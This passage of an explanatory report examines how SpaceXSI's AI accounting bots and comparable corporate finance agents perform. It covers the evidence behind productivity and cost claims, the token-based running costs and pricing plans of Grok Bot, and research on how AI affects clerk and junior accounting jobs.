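In other ways the settings are quite different. The agents in the study were building one product, unsupervised, under an impossible target. At SpaceXSI, questions about an invoice usually have a right answer, the bots can message each other, and each reports to a named person. The study also covered only Claude models, and some of its researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study gives SpaceXSI good reason to test its five bots together, but the 59-point gap doesn't estimate how often they will fail.

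An accounts department also couldn't copy the remedy exactly, because a bot that could change any record would break the segregation of duties. The department could instead let one person or bot see each customer's whole history and stop an invoice or reminder, while leaving corrections to whoever normally makes them.

### What other companies report

The most useful figures from a comparable department are in Microsoft's *Credit & Cash Collection*, which describes a group that collects more than $350 billion a year from 400,000 customers. The group handles over 60,000 emails a month about payments, invoices and account changes. An AI agent now resolves 55% of them on its own, which Microsoft says frees 36,000 hours a year.

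Those two numbers are consistent. Fifty-five per cent of 60,000 emails a month is 396,000 a year, so the saving is about five and a half minutes per email, which seems reasonable for finding an invoice and sending a copy. People still handle the other 27,000 or so emails a month, so even a company with Microsoft's resources needs its staff for much more than the occasional difficult case.

Microsoft doesn't give an error rate or explain what counts as resolved. A customer who got a useless answer and gave up might be counted the same way as one who got the right invoice. Microsoft also says it resolved 260,000 customer inquiries within its agreed time limits, but this measures speed, not accuracy. Microsoft built the agent with Azure AI tools that it sells, so it has the same reason as SpaceXSI to present its finance department as a success.

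Microsoft's invoicing flow in India, which produces about 3,000 invoices a year, is a weaker comparison for Billing Bot because it is better evidence for ordinary automation than for agents.

OpenAI's finance team has more ambitious plans but has shown fewer results. In August 2026, Friar wrote that the team was still building towards a "zero-day close", in which the company's books are always up to date instead of taking days to complete after each month ends. AI would prepare first explanations and flag exceptions, and finance staff would check the numbers and sign them off.

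Friar describes one tool that OpenAI's finance team already uses. It drafts answers to investors' questions in seconds, which used to take hours, and staff then read and edit the drafts. Quick drafts are useful when someone will read them anyway, but they are little evidence of how well an agent would handle invoices that nobody reads before they go out. OpenAI also sells the products its finance team uses.

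Mistras, an American company that inspects industrial equipment, comes closest to what SpaceXSI describes, but it has only just chosen its system. In *Mistras adopts Sidetrade AI to speed cash collection*, Bacudo (2026) reports that several agents from Sidetrade, a specialist in order-to-cash software, will contact customers, assess disputed invoices and decide which debts to pursue across thousands of accounts. Finance staff will set the rules and handle exceptions.

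The article describes a plan and reports no results. Sidetrade cites data showing that American companies are paid 25 days late on average, compared with 18 in Europe, but a national average is a poor baseline for judging one company. Mistras would need to know how late its own customers paid before the agents started, and how many of them disputed their invoices. If customers then paid five days sooner and disputed no more than before, Mistras would have better evidence that collections agents work than any of the sellers has published.

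## What does it do to costs and staffing?

Bains and colleagues make one claim about staffing, that the bots let the department "handle more work without increasing headcount at the same rate", which describes slower hiring. They don't say that anyone lost a job or that the department stopped recruiting, and SpaceX has advertised for accountants in billing and collections.

The claim would also be true if work grew by 50% and staff by 49%. In many departments, work grows faster than staff without AI, because an invoice for 1,000 seats takes about as long to prepare as one for ten. SpaceXSI's revenue grew more than ninefold in a year, but billing two large data centre tenants doesn't require nine times as many accountants.

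### What would test the claim?

A proper test would compare the amount of each type of work, and the hours of everyone who does it, before and after the bots started. Those hours should include contractors' time, overtime, and the time people in other departments spend on the bots. Bains and colleagues give none of these figures.

Counting the work of supervising bots can considerably change the measured gain in productivity. In an invented department, ten people handle 4,000 invoices a month. A year later the department has bots, and twelve people handle 6,000. Each person now handles 500 invoices instead of 400, a rise of 25%. But if engineers elsewhere in the company spend the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs maintaining the bots, the true figure is 6,000 divided by 13.5, or about 444 invoices each, a rise of only 11%.

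The department would also have to look at earlier years. If invoices per person were already rising by 8% a year as staff gained experience and the software improved, the bots would account for only a small part of that 11%.

### Customer support's bolder claims

In September, SpaceXSI reported that its customer support tickets had risen by 175% and that it had hired nobody to deal with them. It said it "might have hired 200 additional people otherwise". Resolving a ticket cost as little as $0.20 to $0.30, compared with $1 to $4 for other AI support tools.

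| Figure | What it rests on | What SpaceXSI leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 175% more tickets | A count | The dates compared, and whether the first count covers both merged teams |
| No new hires | A count | The size of the team, and any use of contractors |
| 200 hires avoided | A guess about what would have happened without Grok Bot | How it made the estimate |
| $0.20 to $0.30 per resolved ticket | Its best results | The average, and the cost of staff time |
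| $1 to $4 for other tools | Other suppliers' prices | Which suppliers |

The first two figures are hard to interpret because the department had just absorbed Cursor's support team. If two teams with 1,000 tickets a week each merge, the combined team has 100% more tickets than either had alone, but it also has both sets of staff. SpaceXSI doesn't say whether it added the two teams' earlier tickets together before calculating the increase. If it did, the 175% is growth rather than a result of the merger.

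The period was also short, since the post appeared only 39 days after the teams began to merge. Few companies could recruit and train 200 support staff in that time, so the lack of new hires isn't very surprising.

If the combined team had about 114 people, simple proportion would give the number 200, since 175% of 114 is about 200. But a support department's work doesn't grow in proportion to its tickets. Bowie and Hopkinson write that hundreds or thousands of customers may be waiting for a reply by the time engineers fix a fault. Most of them need the same answer, which a company without bots can send in bulk, so some of the 200 hypothetical employees would have had little to do.

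The low cost per ticket is more believable. SpaceXSI says "as low as", so the average is presumably higher. The lower end of its range for competitors is roughly right. Sacra's *AI support agents vs help desk SaaS*, an analysis for investors, puts AI support tools at about $0.99 to $1.50 per resolution and human agents at about $10.

On those numbers, the share of tickets a tool can resolve matters more than its price. If a tool that costs $1.40 per resolution handles 80 of every 100 tickets and people handle the other 20 at $10 each, the total is $312. A tool that costs $0.25 per resolution but handles only 70 leaves 30 for people, which brings the total to $317.50. Both success rates are within the 60–80% that Sacra gives for current tools. SpaceXSI's post doesn't give its own success rate, so its low cost per ticket doesn't show that the whole department is cheap to run.

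### Why agents cost more to run than chatbots

On 1 November 2026, a Grok Bot user asked Musk for more usage after running out four days early. According to Osmonbekov, Musk replied that the cost of serving the product "was unsustainably high relative to revenue".

The cost comes from the number of steps. Language models process text as tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. *Grok 4.5*, a blog post by eesel AI, which sells AI support software, lists SpaceXSI's prices for Grok 4.7 as $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. Rereading tokens that the system has recently processed and stored costs $0.50 per million.

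A chatbot answering a short billing question might read 1,000 tokens and write 500, which costs half a cent. A bot preparing an invoice might take 30 steps to open the contract, find the account, look up the usage, and fill in and check the form. At each step, the model has to read its instructions, the relevant documents and a record of what it has done so far. If that averages 40,000 tokens a step, the model reads 1.2 million tokens in all. Say it also writes 500 tokens a step, and 90% of what it reads is already stored. The invoice then costs:

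1.08 × $0.50 + 0.12 × $2 + 0.015 × $6 = $0.87

That is about 170 times the cost of the chatbot's answer. The token counts are invented, and a simple invoice could need far fewer steps. At these prices, SpaceXSI's $0.20 to $0.30 per support ticket would pay for roughly a quarter to a third of this work, which seems a plausible amount for an easy question.

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so those who use their bots more cost SpaceX more without necessarily paying more. Musk told analysts in October that people were using Grok Bot more each week, which is a good sign for the product but raises its costs. Meta's agent, Muse, is also very expensive to run, so Meta expects to make its use of computing ten times as efficient within a year.

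SpaceX can afford the losses for now. At $30 a month each, Grok Bot's 800,000 paid weekly users would bring in $72 million a quarter, about 1% of SpaceXSI's revenue. The division made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, though SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI equipment and buildings that quarter, more than twice the division's revenue. For a business customer, a price increase is therefore a bigger risk than Grok Bot being discontinued.

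### What customers pay

Access to Grok Bot started at $120 a month when it launched in August, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*. On 12 October, SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) announced the current plans, which combine Grok Bot with the Grok chatbot, Cursor and paid features on the social network X. The cheapest plan that includes Grok Bot costs $30 a month.

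Cursor's *Team Pricing* lists the same plans for businesses, which pay for each employee's seat.

| Seat | Monthly price | Weekly usage compared with Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $30 | 1 |
| Super | $100 | 3.75 times |
| Ultra | $200 | 12.5 times |

An Ultra seat is the best value for anyone who would use the whole allowance, since it costs less than seven times as much as a Premium seat. Larger companies can negotiate an Enterprise contract, which has no published price and lets all their staff share one allowance.

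SpaceXSI promised that each new plan would give more usage per dollar than the one it replaced. Three weeks later, TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) reported complaints that the company had cut usage limits. Both could be true, because a plan with half the price and 60% of the allowance gives more usage per dollar but still runs out sooner. Musk's use of "was" may also mean that the cuts were the remedy for the high costs.

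Weekly allowances suit accounting poorly because much of the work comes at the end of the month. A billing clerk's bot might use a quarter of its allowance in each of the first three weeks and need twice its allowance in the fourth. On a Teams plan, employees can't pass unused allowance to one another. According to Cursor's *Plans and billing*, Grok Bot also shares its allowance with Cursor and the Grok apps, so an accountant who asks Grok about tax rules has less left for processing invoices that week.

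After the allowance runs out, the company pays for extra usage from a prepaid balance. Extra usage stops when that balance is empty or the team reaches its monthly limit, so a bot could stop halfway through the month's billing. Administrators can have the balance refill automatically, but they still need to set the limit high enough for the busiest week.

### Why SpaceXSI's own costs are different

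The SpaceXSI group already owns the computers and the models, so it pays for electricity, wear and staff instead of a customer's subscription. If the accounting department's budget doesn't include a share of these costs, the bots will look almost free to the people who decide how much to use them.

The bots run on computers that SpaceX could rent to someone else. Musk told analysts that the company aimed to divide its computing equally between its own AI products and outside tenants, and that tenants were renewing their contracts at higher prices. The cost of Billing Bot therefore includes the rent that Anthropic or Google would have paid for the capacity it uses. For five accounting bots this is probably small, but it rises with every department that adopts bots.

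SpaceXSI also saves money in ways a customer can't. Its staff can ask the people who build Grok Bot to fix a problem, and the cost of that help may not appear in the accounting budget either. An outside company might have to wait or pay a consultant.

Customers may currently pay less than it costs SpaceX to serve them. A department that plans its staffing around today's price should check whether the plan would still work at two or three times that price.

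### A break-even example

The following example shows which costs matter most. Its assumptions are invented, except for the base wage. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks at $49,210 in May 2024, or about $24 an hour. Adding 50% for benefits, office space and equipment brings that to $36 an hour.

- A clerk takes 12 minutes to prepare an invoice by hand, which costs $7.20.
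- A bot's usage costs $1 per invoice, slightly more than in the earlier calculation.
- A clerk spends two minutes reviewing each of the bot's invoices, which costs $1.20.
- The Billing Lead spends ten hours a month testing the bot and updating its instructions, at $60 an hour.
- The bot and the clerk make equally many mistakes.

The bot saves $7.20 − $1 − $1.20 = $5 per invoice, but the lead's time costs $600 a month whatever the number of invoices. The department breaks even at 120 invoices a month. With 500, it saves:

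500 × $5 − $600 = $1,900 a month

The price of the bot affects the saving only moderately. If usage cost $3 per invoice instead of $1, the department would still save $900. Review time has a larger effect. The whole saving would disappear if the clerk needed a little over eight minutes per invoice instead of two, and a clerk who has to open the contract and look for amendments could easily take that long.

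Billing Bot's error rate matters most to a department's costs, much more than the price of a seat. A wrong invoice might cost $200 on average, through an undetected undercharge, a late payment or an annoyed customer. If Billing Bot produced ten more wrong invoices a month than the clerk would have, or 2% of the total, they would cost $2,000 and turn the saving into a loss.

The company doesn't automatically save the $1,900, either. The bot frees about 83 hours of clerks' time a month, roughly half a full-time job. The company still pays for those hours, so it benefits only if the clerk does other useful work or if it can put off hiring someone. This makes Bains and colleagues' claim more believable, because growth is the easiest way to turn saved hours into saved wages. One clerk working 160 hours a month can prepare 800 invoices by hand. If the number doubled, the department would need a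 second clerk to prepare them by hand, but one clerk could review 1,600 invoices prepared by the bot in about 53 hours.

### What is happening to jobs in accounts departments?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected American accounts departments to employ fewer clerks even before agents like Grok Bot existed. In 2025 it projected that the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks would fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034, from about 1.6 million. It also expected declines for bill collectors and for financial clerks, a group that includes billing clerks. It projected that the number of accountants and auditors, who usually need a degree and had median pay of $81,680, would grow by 5%.

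A 6% decline is a loss of nearly 100,000 jobs over ten years. Employers would still need to fill about 170,000 clerk jobs a year because so many people retire or move to other work. A company can therefore reduce its accounting staff quite quickly without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. The BLS relies heavily on past trends, however, so it would not have foreseen a sudden improvement in AI agents.

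The best evidence on accountants' own work is *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), which combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used generative AI supported 55% more clients a week. They also moved about 8.5% of their time, or three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms that used AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner.

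This fits SpaceXSI's claim well, since 55% more clients per accountant would let a firm grow considerably before it had to hire. But the accountants chose whether to use AI. Those who did may already have been faster or more ambitious, or may have had simpler clients, so the software probably didn't cause the whole difference.

Higher output hasn't clearly affected pay or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accounting, to official employment records. AI chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the data were good enough to rule out an average change of more than a percent or two. However, the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI to draft text and answer questions, which still requires a worker.

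### Fewer first jobs?

Studies that look separately at young workers are more worrying. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected each employer as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

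*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) found a similar pattern in data on 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. The study counted firms as adopters of generative AI if they had advertised for people to integrate it into the business. After 2022, the number of junior staff at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more. Their senior staff continued to grow. SpaceXSI describes the same kind of change in its accounting department, although it doesn't say which jobs it would otherwise have filled.

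Neither study proves that AI caused the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed occupations, had overhired during the pandemic. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from others in ways that affect whom they hire. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory, reached a more cautious conclusion. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in exposed occupations. Young people were about 14% less likely to start a new job in those occupations than in 2022, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

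The hopeful reading has good support for people who already have accounting jobs. A clerk who no longer has to copy purchase order numbers can find out why a large customer always pays late, or persuade the sales department to stop writing ambiguous discounts. Choi and Xie found accountants shifting to this kind of work, and the BLS expects demand for accountants to rise, which suggests that employers will pay for it.

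Clerks learn to handle unusual cases by doing routine ones first. Someone who has prepared several hundred ordinary invoices notices when the next one looks odd. At SpaceXSI, the bots handle the ordinary cases and pass the odd ones to the Billing Lead, who presumably learned the job before there were bots. This works well as long as the department can hire such people. If most companies stop training clerks, each will save on junior wages for a few years and then have to compete for a shrinking number of experienced accountants.

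Choi and Xie's results add to this concern because experienced accountants made better use of the software and stepped in when it reported low confidence. A beginner who only approves a bot's work may never learn to do this. Someone who has never had to look for a discount in a contract will find it hard to notice when an invoice leaves one out.

An accounts department could solve part of this problem cheaply. Somebody has to recalculate a sample of the bot's invoices from the signed contracts anyway, and a junior accountant could do it. The Billing Lead would review any differences. Fifty invoices a month at 12 minutes each would take ten hours and cost $360 in the example above, leaving most of the $1,900 saving. After a year, the junior would have worked through 600 real contracts.
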